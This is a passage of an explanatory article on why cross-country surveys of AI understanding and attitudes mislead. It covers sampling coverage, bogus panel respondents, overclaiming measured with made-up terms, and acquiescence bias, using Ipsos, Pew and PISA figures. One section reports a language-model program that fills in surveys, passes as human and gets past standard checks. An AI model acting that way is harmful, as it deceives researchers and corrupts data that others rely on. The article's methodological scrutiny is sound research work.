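Interviewing more people does not reduce the error that comes from leaving some people out of a survey. That error is small when the survey covers nearly everyone, or when the people it misses would have answered like the rest. For a question about AI, the second condition is unlikely to hold. In every country that Pew surveyed, people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, Poushter and colleagues found that 68% of near-constant users had heard a lot, compared with 26% of everyone else. The national figure of 34% implies that near-constant users are about a fifth of Polish adults. A survey that covered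 only them would report about 68%, double the true share.

An online panel probably has a larger share of those people than the population does. If they made up 40% of a Polish panel, the panel would show 43% instead of 34%. Weighting by age and education would remove only part of the excess, which it can do because young and educated people are online more. To correct for this, Pew weights its American panel by frequency of internet use, among other traits. In a 21-country AI survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) weighted its samples outside the United States by gender, age, region and, where it had the data, education.

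### People who answer only for the reward

Even people a survey reaches may not answer it in earnest. This is mainly a problem in opt-in online panels, whose members signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. For the Google survey, Ipsos combined its own online panels with those of partner firms and with "river" sampling, which means inviting people who happen to be browsing. It states that this method "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense", meaning there was no list of the population from which to draw names at random. The usual margin of error does not apply without random selection, so Ipsos gives a "credibility interval" instead. For 1,000 people it is 3.8 points either way, or 5.3 after allowing for unequal weights. That range is trustworthy only if, after weighting, people who join panels resemble people who do not.

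Some panel members click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the payment. Researchers call them bogus respondents, and Pew Research Center has caught them by asking about things that almost nobody has done. In 2022 it asked an opt-in sample of Americans whether they were licensed to operate a particular class of nuclear submarine. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* reports that 12% of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic, although the true share rounds to 0%. Pew suspects that bogus respondents claim to belong to these groups to get past screening questions, so the figures don't show that young or Hispanic people lie in surveys.

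Opt-in samples distort estimates of rare opinions most. In December 2023, a widely reported opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question in the same words, 3% agreed.

The newest test, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), analyses answers from 11,114 Americans in November 2024. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though only two such ships have ever existed. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of four such trap questions. On 15 ordinary yes/no questions, 7% said yes at least ten times. In an earlier Pew study, that share was between 1% and 2% in surveys that recruit at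 random.

Bogus respondents who agree with everything raise the share of people who appear to say they understand AI. If a share *b* of the sample always agrees and a share *t* of the rest agree sincerely, the survey will show *b* + (1 − *b*) × *t*. Suppose 65% of sincere respondents say they understand AI. The survey would show 67.5% if 7% of the sample always agreed, and 71% if 18% did. An error of two to six points would be serious for a trend from one year to the next, but bogus respondents distort rare opinions far more. A belief that 2% of people hold would appear to have 9% support even if only 7% of the sample always agreed.

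These are American figures for one set of panels, and the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower. Ipsos may also have removed many bogus respondents before publishing. But bogus respondents could not have produced the gap between Japan and Indonesia. If sincere Indonesians had agreed at Japan's rate of 41%, about 85% of the Indonesian sample would have to be bogus to bring agreement up to 91%. An equal share of bogus respondents in every country would narrow the gaps between countries without changing their order.

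Whether screening helps depends on the method. When Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the share saying yes ten or more times fell from 7% to 1%. An automatic screening service lowered it to 2%, though it flagged nearly half the sample. Checking names and addresses against a commercial voter database raised the share to 12%. About half the respondents had declined to give their details, and these were mostly sincere people who valued their privacy, while some of the bogus respondents gave details good enough to match. A pollster's claim to have verified its respondents is therefore of little use unless the pollster explains how.

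### Programs that fill in surveys

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have added another kind of false respondent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that completes surveys by itself and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The program gave answers that looked human and got past the usual checks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In the paper's summary, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

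Westwood showed that this is possible, and the argument since then has been about how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program that completes one survey from a link it is given has done much less than one that joins a panel, builds a credible history and keeps answering undetected. They also say Westwood did not release the code, so nobody else can repeat the test. The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, the online panel company, and another used to advise it.

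Prolific also funded the best evidence on how often machines answer surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher on the reply, and colleagues collected about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and judged fewer than 1% likely to be machine-generated. At a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Gordon attributes the flagged answers to old-fashioned scripts because most were poor, whereas the chatbots that the team tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. In an earlier trial with known cases, the detection tool flagged all 125 machine-completed surveys and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood points out that Prolific has not let outsiders examine the tool and has a financial stake in the result.

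Both objections are fair, but the low figure is still more useful for judging surveys already published. The study covers good panels at one moment, and the companies already rated its participants highly. Gordon would not confidently predict even a couple of months ahead.

A careless person may agree with every statement, but a capable program would answer in keeping with the character its owner gave it. It might claim a good understanding of AI or a poor one, so the direction of the error in self-reported understanding is hard to guess. On a knowledge test, the program would get most of the answers right. A few programs in the sample would therefore inflate the score, and the effect would grow as researchers' questions got better at separating people who understand AI from people who only say they do.

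For now, people are probably a larger problem than bots. Leib Litman, a researcher who tracks survey fraud, found online groups whose members trade advice on getting into surveys. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Litman's conclusion that much of what looks like a bot is a person in another country who knows little English. In an international comparison, such a person also adds an answer to the wrong country's results.

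### What sampling cannot explain

Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 15 of the 21 countries in the table. Among these 15, the correlation weakens from −0.61 to −0.49, whereas the reversal should disappear if Ipsos's better-connected samples were its only cause. Without Japan the correlation is −0.37, which could easily be chance with 14 countries. Coverage therefore probably accounts for part of the reversal, including much of Indonesia's extreme position. It does not explain why the two sets of answers fail to rise together in countries where both surveys reached most of the population.

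Japan is the hardest case because correcting the known faults of the Ipsos sample would probably widen the gap with Pew's result. About 2,000 people in Japan answered the 2025 Ipsos survey, and 41% said they had a good understanding of AI while 48% said they did not. An online sample should lean towards people who are comfortable with technology, so adding the people it missed would probably lower the 41%. Removing any bogus respondents who agree with everything would lower it too.

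South Korea shows the opposite pattern. There, 70% told Ipsos that they understand AI, but only 21% told Pew that they had heard a lot about it. South Korea is 29 points ahead of Japan in the Ipsos survey and 32 points behind it in the Pew survey. Sampling could explain this only if the samples were badly skewed in opposite directions in two rich neighbouring countries. It seems more likely that the two questions measure different things, and that Japanese and Korean respondents have different standards for calling their understanding good.

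### Reading a methodology note

The first thing to check is the population the firm tried to represent, which may be narrower than the report's title suggests. The methodology note, usually on the last page, describes it. Ipsos, for example, prints "online adults under age 75" beneath its charts. Leaving out the oldest people makes a country look better informed about AI. In Japan, 39% of people aged 50 and over had heard a lot about it, compared with 77% of those under 35.

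The next thing to check is how the firm found its respondents. If it drew addresses or phone numbers at random, nearly everyone had some chance of selection. The word "panel" doesn't show which method a firm used, because Pew recruits its American panel at random, while most commercial panels consist of volunteers. "Nationally representative" can describe either kind, and for a volunteer panel it generally means only that the firm weighted the sample to match the census on a few traits. It helps to check which traits the firm left out, especially internet use.

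The method should also be the same in every country and every year that the report compares. In the Google survey, Ipsos used a randomly recruited panel in the United States and volunteers in the other 20 countries, so part of any gap between Americans and the rest could come from the method. India's sample changed between 2025 and 2026, so part of any trend there could come from that change.

Good notes also give the number of respondents the firm removed, the checks it used to find them, and the share who answered "don't know". If a note gives only the dates and the number of interviews, it is safest to describe the result as the views of people in that country who take that kind of survey. The note for the 2026 Indian figure supports a more exact description, which is that 82% of affluent Indians who answered an online survey said they have a good understanding of AI.

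## Measuring overclaiming with made-up terms

Even a perfectly drawn sample contains people who say they know things they don't. Psychologists call this overclaiming and measure it by asking about things that do not exist, such as an invented law or scientific term. Anyone who claims to know about such a thing must be wrong.

In a well-known early example, published in 1980, Bishop and colleagues asked people for their views on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and some gave an opinion. They may have judged the act by its name or assumed that no interviewer would ask about a made-up law, so they were not necessarily lying. A poll about a real AI law could draw similar answers from people who have never heard of it, and the published percentages would not separate them from people who have read it.

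Asking about one made-up term shows that some respondents will claim to know things that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how much those people know about real things, so researchers have to ask about both real and made-up terms.

### Mixing real and made-up terms

Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) turned this idea into a standard method in *The Over-Claiming Technique*. Their questionnaire lists 150 items in ten fields, from the physical sciences to consumer products, and people rate how familiar each one is from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. In every group of 15 items, three are foils, made-up terms included to detect overclaiming. The physical sciences list includes the foils "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid" alongside real items such as "photon" and "plate tectonics".

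The researchers then calculate the share of real items and the share of foils that each person claims to know. In the first full study, 137 Canadian students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils. The difference between the two shares indicates how well a person can tell real items from foils. If a student claims to know half of each, their claims about the real items are no evidence of knowledge.

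Paulhus and colleagues calculate two scores from these shares. Accuracy is how well a person separates real items from foils, and bias is how readily they say they know something, whether or not it is real. Accuracy was associated with scores on an intelligence test (a standardised coefficient of 0.52, which can be read much like a correlation). Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, also found that accuracy was strongly associated with scores on two standard IQ tests. Bias was associated with narcissism (0.35) and with how boastful students seemed to the other members of their discussion group after seven weekly meetings.

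Overclaiming seems to be a fairly stable habit. In a small trial with 44 students, bias scores from two sessions eight weeks apart correlated at 0.80. Reversing the rating scale for one field did not change the results, so the students were not simply favouring one end of the scale.

### Two ways to correct a percentage

A pollster who has surveyed a country about a real term and a made-up one can use the answers about the made-up term to correct the figure for the real one. The two common ways of doing this can rank the same two countries in opposite orders.

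The simpler correction treats knowledge as all or nothing. Let *p* be the share of people who claim the real term, *f* the share who claim the foil, and *k* the share who really know the real term. Everyone who knows it says yes. Of those who don't, a share *f* say yes anyway, just as they do for the foil. So *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *f*, which rearranges to

$$k = \frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

This is the earlier calculation for bogus respondents who always agree, worked backwards.

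The other method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It treats familiarity as a matter of degree. Every term gives a person some feeling of familiarity, stronger on average for real terms than for foils, and the person says yes when the feeling passes a certain threshold. The distance between the two averages is the accuracy score, called *d′* ("d prime"):

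$$d' = z(p) - z(f)$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The average of *z*(*p*) and *z*(*f*) gives a score for readiness to say yes.

Take two invented countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim the real term (*p*) | 80% | 60% |
| Claim the foil (*f*) | 40% | 5% |
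| Simple correction | 67% | 58% |
| *d′* | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Readiness to say yes | 0.29 | −0.70 |

The simple correction ranks A above B, while *d′* ranks B above A, because they make different predictions about what people in A would say if they were as strict with themselves as people in B, so that only 5% of them claimed the foil. Under the simple correction, 67% of people in A know the term and would still say so. With the few remaining guessers, 68% would claim it, compared with 60% in B. Under signal detection, many of A's yes answers about the real term came from vague feelings of familiarity that would no longer pass the threshold, so only 29% would still claim it, about half of B's figure.

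Researchers can check, at least roughly, which prediction is right by offering more than two answers. Suppose the survey in country A lets people choose between "heard of it" and "know it well", and only 5% say they know the foil well. The simple correction fits if about 68% say they know the real term well, while signal detection fits if about 29% do. This is one advantage of a graded scale like the one Paulhus and colleagues used, which let them repeat the calculation at six thresholds and average the results.

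Without such a check, it seems best to report both. The simple correction is easier to understand because its result is a share of people. Country B's *d′* of 1.9 means that, if the method's assumptions hold, people there who saw one real term and one foil side by side would pick the real one as more familiar about 91 times in 100, compared with 78 in country A.

Signal detection is also very sensitive to small changes when few people claim the foil. If country B's foil claims fell from 5% to 2%, its *d′* would rise from 1.9 to 2.3, while the simple correction would rise only from 58% to 59%. A few careless or bogus respondents can cause a three-point difference, so a gap in *d′* between two countries with very low foil rates may reflect the quality of their panels more than knowledge.

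### Three fake concepts in 64 countries

The largest use of foils so far was in the 2012 round of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries every few years. Students were asked how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, three of which were fake: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Because the same students also took a mathematics test, researchers could check whether correcting for the foils brought claimed knowledge closer to real knowledge.

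Correcting for overclaiming made claimed familiarity match test scores much better across countries. Vonkova, Papajoanu and Stipek (2018), in *Enhancing the Cross-Cultural Comparability of Self-Reports Using the Overclaiming Technique*, analysed the answers of 275,904 students in 64 countries and regions. Before the correction, the correlation between a country's average claimed familiarity with the concepts and its average test score was 0.13, which could easily be chance. After it, the correlation was 0.66. If you compared two countries, the one with the higher claimed familiarity would also have the higher test score about 54 times in 100 before the correction and 73 times after it.

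The correction also removed some odd results. Before it, students in countries that rank as less corrupt claimed less familiarity with mathematics (a correlation of −0.45), but afterwards the correlation was 0.07. Vonkova and colleagues found the strongest exaggeration in Southern Europe and the weakest in Western Europe. Accuracy was high in East Asia and low in Southern and Central America.

This helps to explain why education researchers often find that self-reports and achievement go together within countries but not between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that in both country X and country Y, students who score 100 points higher on a test rate their familiarity half a step higher. Students in Y average 100 points more than students in X, so if everyone used the scale in the same way, Y's average rating would be half a step higher. But if students in X rate themselves 0.7 of a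 step higher than equally able students in Y, X's average rating will be 0.2 of a step higher than Y's. A researcher who looked at only one country would find that better students rate themselves higher and might conclude that the ratings work well, even though they put the two countries in the wrong order.

Averages still work well where people share a standard. Among Czech students in PISA, Voňková found that accuracy on the foil questions correlated with reading scores at 0.49 across students and 0.71 across schools.

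The reversed rankings of Ipsos and Pew look much like this paradox, and the PISA results support that interpretation in some countries. Indonesian students exaggerated a lot and had low accuracy, while Japanese students exaggerated little, which fits Indonesia's place at the top of the Ipsos ranking and Japan's at the bottom. But South Korean students also exaggerated little and were accurate, although Korean adults rate their understanding of AI far higher than Japanese adults do. Teenagers' claims about mathematics therefore don't reliably predict what adults in the same country will say about AI.

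The foils may also work differently once translated. Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2023), in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data*, avoided this problem by using only the nine countries where most people speak English, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. They had first released the work as a discussion paper, *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (2019), which covers 40,550 students.

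Overclaiming varied among English-speaking countries. Students in the United States and Canada overclaimed most, at about 0.2 standard deviations above the average. Australia, New Zealand, England and Wales were in the middle, and Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland were lowest, with Scotland at −0.21. The gap between the United States and Scotland is a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American student would overclaim more than a randomly chosen Scottish student about 61 times in 100. That is a modest difference between two people, but the gap is nearly as large as the 0.46 standard deviations between emerging and advanced economies in the Melbourne survey's self-ratings. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, but it shows that a gap of about that size can appear between countries that share a language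 and much of their history.

### Who overclaims, and why

Jerrim and colleagues also compared groups within each country. Boys overclaimed more than girls in all nine, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in most. Students from better-off families overclaimed more than those from poorer ones. If adults do the same, part of any lead that men or wealthier people have in self-rated understanding of AI comes from a greater readiness to claim knowledge.

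Students who overclaimed also rated themselves highly on other things. About two thirds of the quarter who overclaimed most were confident that they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the quarter who overclaimed least. A large difference in confidence remained among students with similar test scores at the same school. The overclaimers were also more likely to say that they persevere with hard problems. People who overstate their understanding in an AI survey may therefore also overstate their skill and care.

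Careless answering is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although a student who chose the top answer for every question would seem to know all three fake concepts. Overclaiming was unrelated to how much effort students said they had put into the PISA test (a correlation of 0.01), and students who overclaimed reported skipping school as often as the others. However, the effort measure relied on students' own reports.

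The most relevant experiments for AI surveys are in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), which found that people overclaim more in subjects where they consider themselves knowledgeable. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of them invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual financial knowledge.

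To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, the team gave one group an easy quiz about American cities, a second group a hard one and a third group none. People who took the easy quiz thought afterward that they knew more about geography, and they were then more likely than the others to claim knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

The Ipsos statement asks for the kind of general self-assessment that predicted overclaiming in these studies, so people who agree with it are probably more likely than others to claim knowledge of a made-up AI term. Using a chatbot might have the same effect as the easy quiz, since a person who gets a good answer within seconds may feel that they understand the technology. The experiments did not involve AI, so this is a guess, but it fits the higher self-ratings among experienced users in the Louisville student study.

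A later analysis by the same three researchers, which combined 17 of their studies, found that people who actually knew more about a subject were somewhat less likely to overclaim in it, while feeling like an expert made overclaiming more likely. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, summarises the analysis. *Learning More Than You Can Know* makes the related point that introductory education leaves people with too generous a view of what they know.

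It is less clear whether overclaimers are vain. Paulhus and colleagues linked overclaiming to narcissism in each of their four studies. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (2021) found no link with narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy, but found a medium-sized correlation with confidence. Confidence is therefore the safer explanation, and people using AI surveys need not assume that respondents who overclaim are vain.

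### Foils in surveys about AI

No large opinion survey about AI appears to have used made-up terms to measure overclaiming. Ipsos, Pew, Gallup and the Melbourne team ask about AI in general or about real tools and uses of it. The closest thing is Mercer's trap question about Fizzypress, a made-up social media platform, but it was meant to catch bogus respondents rather than measure knowledge. So nobody knows how much people overclaim about AI, or in which countries they do it most.

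The best available guide to what such a survey might find is a study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, on how many people had heard of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The researchers also asked about "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase they had made up and that returned no results in a web search. Over 12% of people said they had heard of the made-up phrase.

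An overclaiming rate of 12% matters much more for a rare term than for one most people know. If 80% claim to know a real term, the simple correction lowers the figure to 77%. If 20% claim to know a specialist term, it lowers the figure to 9%, which would make more than half of the claims false. The share of people who say they have heard of AI probably needs little correction, but the share who say they have heard of a particular AI law or a technical idea such as a "context window" may need a lot.

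The "globally neutral advocacy" result also illustrates the most common objection to the method, that foils may resemble real things. All three words are familiar, so people may have thought they could work out the phrase's meaning, even though the survey told them not to claim a term for that reason. Similarly, someone who half remembers chlorine may recognise "cholarine" or take it for a misprint. Jerrim and colleagues found that many students who claimed "proper number" did not claim the other two fake concepts, perhaps because they had read it too quickly. *Vocabulary overclaiming* raises the same problem and warns that the choice of foils can affect how many people claim them.

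The choice of foil can change a country's result considerably. If country A's 40% came from a foil that resembles a real term, and only 20% would have claimed to know a less familiar-looking one, its corrected figure would rise from 67% to 75% and its *d′* from 1.1 to 1.7. A careful survey would therefore use several foils, the same ones in every country, and report the result for each separately. Foils are harder to choose for AI because new terms appear all the time. A phrase that nobody uses when the questionnaire is written may be a product's name by the time the interviews start, and a person who then claims to know it may be right.

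Another objection is that overclaiming may reflect mistaken memory rather than boasting. Paulhus and colleagues accept that some of what they measured comes from a general memory bias unrelated to narcissism, and they think most overclaimers believe their own claims. When they warned students that some of the items did not exist, the students claimed less, as would be expected if some people exaggerate on purpose or do not stop to think. But in the experiments by Atir and colleagues, people who thought of themselves as experts still overclaimed more than others after a warning, which suggests that they were not just trying to impress anyone.

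People may claim to know a made-up term because they misremember or because they are boasting. The reason doesn't matter when correcting a percentage, since the claim is false either way, but it does matter when trying to prevent overclaiming. Schnapp (2023), in *The Randomized Overclaiming Method (ROME)*, describes an earlier experiment in which a warning about made-up items reduced false claims to know social services agencies, while teaching people a way of searching their memory did not. Schnapp's own experiment used 40 real English words and 20 invented ones, such as "pulsh", with German speakers who cared about their English. Asking them to be honest and reminding them that nobody knows everything had no significant effect. The experiment was small and could have missed a weak effect, but a polite request for honesty at the top of an AI questionnaire is probably not enough. A warning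 about made-up terms looks more promising, provided that people in every country get the same one, because a warning given to only some respondents will create differences between them.

Foils also don't show whether people understand the real terms they claim to know. A person who claims to know "neural network" and rejects every foil may have only seen the term in headlines. *Vocabulary overclaiming* likewise argues that claims about real terms mix knowledge with self-flattery, and that separating the two requires a knowledge test. Foils can substitute for such a test when a survey has only a minute to spare, but, like some of those tests, they favour people who know the vocabulary of AI.

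A foil rate cannot be subtracted from an Ipsos-style figure, because the formula needs a real item and a foil of the same kind, and there is no fake version of "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is". Putting the 72% who agreed in 2026 and the 12% from Rethink Priorities into the simple correction gives 68%, but the result is meaningless. People who claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy" were wrong about a phrase, whereas people who agree that they understand AI are judging themselves against their own standard, which foils do not measure.

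Asking the same people both questions would still be useful. If 72% of all respondents agreed that they understand AI, but only 60% of those who rejected every made-up term did, the self-ratings would partly reflect a readiness to claim knowledge. The 60% would not be the true figure either, because some people who reject every made-up term are cautious and understate what they know. But if the gap between the two percentages were 30 points in one country and 5 in another, that would be a good reason not to compare the countries' headline figures.

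## Separating real agreement from a habit of agreeing

A person can reject every made-up term on a list and still agree with almost any statement in the rest of the questionnaire. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for this habit of agreeing regardless of content. The Ipsos figures are especially vulnerable to it because Ipsos counts the people who agree with a statement. If someone has no view but tends to say yes when in doubt, Ipsos counts them among the 72% who say they understand AI, alongside people who do understand it.

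Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, list three explanations from earlier research. People may agree because of their personality, out of deference to a researcher of higher status, or because they don't know how to answer. Personality would raise every agree/disagree figure by a similar amount, while not knowing how to answer would mostly raise figures on unfamiliar subjects. Many respondents have probably never had to judge how well they understand AI.

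### How much the habit can add

Hill and Roberts, political scientists at the University of California San Diego, measured the habit of agreeing across six surveys in the United States and China. They asked 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories, and for each one showed people at random either a statement or its opposite, for instance that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who accepted a statement would match the share who rejected its opposite, apart from chance.

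In 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the claim when endorsing it meant saying yes. The gap was small for some questions, such as whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon, and very large for others. When Hill and Roberts stated that the FBI director had alerted Congress to newly discovered emails concerning Hillary Clinton, which was true, 64% of Americans agreed. When they stated that the director had not done so, only 22% disagreed. A journalist would report from the first result that most Americans knew about a major event of the 2016 election, and from the second that about one in five did.

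The two versions together allow a correction. Let *P* be the share who agree with the statement and *R* the share who reject its opposite. If the habit raises *P* by as much as it lowers *R*, then

$$\text{belief} = \frac{P+R}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{P-R}{2}$$

This gives a belief of 43% and a bias of 21 points for the FBI question. Hill and Roberts stress that nobody has tested the assumption of equal effects, and they advise researchers to publish both versions beside the corrected figure.

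Ipsos could do the same with its statement about understanding by showing a random half of its respondents "I do not have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is" instead. If 72% of the other half agreed with the original statement and 60% of this half disagreed with the reversed one, the corrected figure would be the average, 66%. The earlier formula for people who agree with everything gives a similar answer, with 12% of the sample always agreeing and 68% of the rest thinking they understand AI.

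The size of the bias depends heavily on who is answering. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the online platform that Hill and Roberts had used in 2020, and with 3,036 people from a better panel. The average gap between the two wordings was about 15 points in the original survey, 12 in the repeat on the same platform and 5 on the better panel. By the formula above, the habit of agreeing would add six or seven points to a figure from the weaker platform and two or three to a figure from the better panel.

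Cruz and colleagues had started from an odd pattern in the original data, in which people with more education seemed to acquiesce more, the reverse of what decades of research had found. A coding error in the records of 14 respondents had hidden this. In a published correction, Hill and Roberts (2025) accepted the finding and called for further study, but stood by their main result. On the better panel, Cruz and colleagues found no relation between education and acquiescence. They concluded that careless or dishonest panel members, some of whom probably claimed degrees they did not have, had produced the original pattern. The pattern persisted on the weaker platform even among people who passed every attention check.

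In an international survey, some of what looks like a national habit of agreeing may therefore come from the panel a polling firm uses in that country. A panel with many bogus respondents would make a country look agreeable even if its people are not.

### Do some countries agree more than others?

Differences between countries also appear outside opt-in panels. In 2006, Anne-Wil Harzing, a scholar of international management, compared answers to a mail survey in 26 countries. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises the results. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in China tended to choose the middle of the scale, while those in India and Malaysia favoured its ends. Of the 26 countries, Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement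 and the most answers in the middle.

Harzing's result for Japan may explain part of the 29-point gap between Japan and South Korea in the 2025 Ipsos survey, which sampling could not explain. In direct comparisons, Koreans agree with survey statements more readily than Americans do. If Koreans tend to agree and Japanese people tend to avoid agreeing, some of that gap would appear even if both publics believed they understood AI equally well. This would also fit the PISA result, in which Korean students rarely claimed to know fake mathematical concepts, because rating one's familiarity with a term is a different task from agreeing with a statement. People who agree readily with statements can still be careful about claiming to know a term.

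National differences in acquiescence are fairly stable across surveys. Estimates from separate large surveys correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the surveys put different questions to different people. This means that one survey's estimates account for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation between countries in another's.

However, those surveys all used agree/disagree scales. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, varied the form of the questions and found that the differences between nationalities changed with it. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues likewise found that the kinds of people who acquiesce when comparing themselves with a short portrait of someone differ from those who acquiesce when rating statements. Acquiescence also varies with the subject: people agree most readily with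 statements about themselves in countries with strong family ties, but with descriptions of others in countries that are relaxed about uncertainty. A pollster therefore cannot take a country's "acquiescence score" from one survey and subtract it from an answer in another.

Asking about facts instead of opinions would not get rid of the problem. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) analysed answers from 152,514 people in 22 countries to an international survey of adult skills. They found response styles in the factual questions, with a pattern across countries much like that in attitude questions.

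*What is Style and What is Bias in Cross-Cultural Comparisons?* describes a method for combining many studies and reports a preliminary finding that acquiescence has a small but systematic effect on answers. In an appendix, Hill and Roberts put the average bias at 6.8 points in their American samples and 4.7 points higher in their Chinese ones. Part of that difference may not be a national trait, since many of the statements were about American politics and would have been less familiar in China. A five-point difference between countries is enough to change the order in the middle of a ranking but far too small to explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

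### Excited and nervous at the same time

Ipsos asks everyone whether they agree with two statements, that products and services using AI make them excited and that such products make them nervous. A person who agrees out of habit will say yes to both, so the net score (the share who say they are excited minus the share who say they are nervous) should be less affected by the habit than either figure alone.

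In the 2026 survey, three countries with very different levels of excitement have the same net score.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Net score | Must have agreed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 | At least 42% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 | At least 38% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 | Possibly none |

The last column is calculated from the two shares. In India, they add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

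The Ipsos offices in these countries published the raw figures with their own interpretations. Ipsos (2026) headed its Indian results "Excitement outpaces anxiety", which is true, but the margin is exactly the same as in Japan. In its Thai release, Ipsos (2026) called Thailand "one of the world's most optimistic markets". Stanford HAI also ranks Southeast Asia among the most optimistic regions, then reports that more than 80% of respondents in Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and China expect AI to change their lives profoundly, but a person who dreads the change could agree with that statement as readily as one who looks forward to it.

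The figures could mean that Indians, Thais and Japanese people feel the same about AI and that Indians and Thais just say yes more often, but they don't prove it. Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes a habit of agreeing only if the habit adds the same number of points to both answers. If it adds 32 points to each in India, the net score cancels it exactly. But it might add more to one answer than to the other, for at least two reasons.

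People who always agree raise an unpopular answer more than a popular one, because fewer people would have given the unpopular answer anyway. Suppose 20% of a sample agree with everything, while 70% of the others are excited about AI and 50% are nervous about it. The survey would show 76% excited and 60% nervous. That adds six points to excitement and ten to nervousness, so the net score (excited minus nervous) falls from +20 to +16. In general, if a share *b* always agree, the net score shrinks to (1 − *b*) times its true value.

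Under the same model, habitual agreement with everything cannot fully explain India's results. Lowering India's excitement from 79% to Japan's 47% would require about 60% of the Indian sample to be people who always agree, and only 7% of the rest would then be nervous, which is not believable. A milder tendency for undecided people to say yes, acting on each question separately, could produce the pattern more easily.

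People may also agree more readily with a cheerful statement than with an anxious one. If politeness or good humour added 15 points to "excited" and only five to "nervous", the net score would be ten points too high, even though it would appear to be corrected for the habit of agreeing.

A net score does not correct for a change of sample either. In the 2025 survey, 65% of Indians said they were excited and 66% said they were nervous, as Apeejay News reported in *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*, which gives a net score of −1. A year later it was +16. Excitement had risen by 14 points and nervousness had fallen by three, so people were not simply agreeing more, but Ipsos had also switched to a more affluent Indian sample. The match with Japan therefore depends partly on which year is used.

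Some differences between countries are too large for a habit of agreeing to explain. In 2026, China's net score was +43 and the United States' was −31. If the habit affects both questions equally, it can shrink a net score towards zero but cannot change its sign. If the two publics felt the same, the habit would have to favour "excited" over "nervous" by 74 points more in China than in the United States to produce these scores. The widest gap Hill and Roberts found between opposite wordings of any question was 46 points, and that was an extreme case. We can safely conclude that the Chinese people in the Ipsos sample feel better about AI than the Americans do, but not that the difference is exactly 74 points.

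### An answer that ought to be rare

Another Ipsos question, about how people's trust in a generative AI tool would change if advertisers influenced its answers, works as a check on careless answering, although Ipsos did not design it as one. On average across the 32 countries, 46% said they would trust the tool less, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), and in 15 countries a majority said so. In India, 54% said they would trust it more, compared with 6% in Canada.

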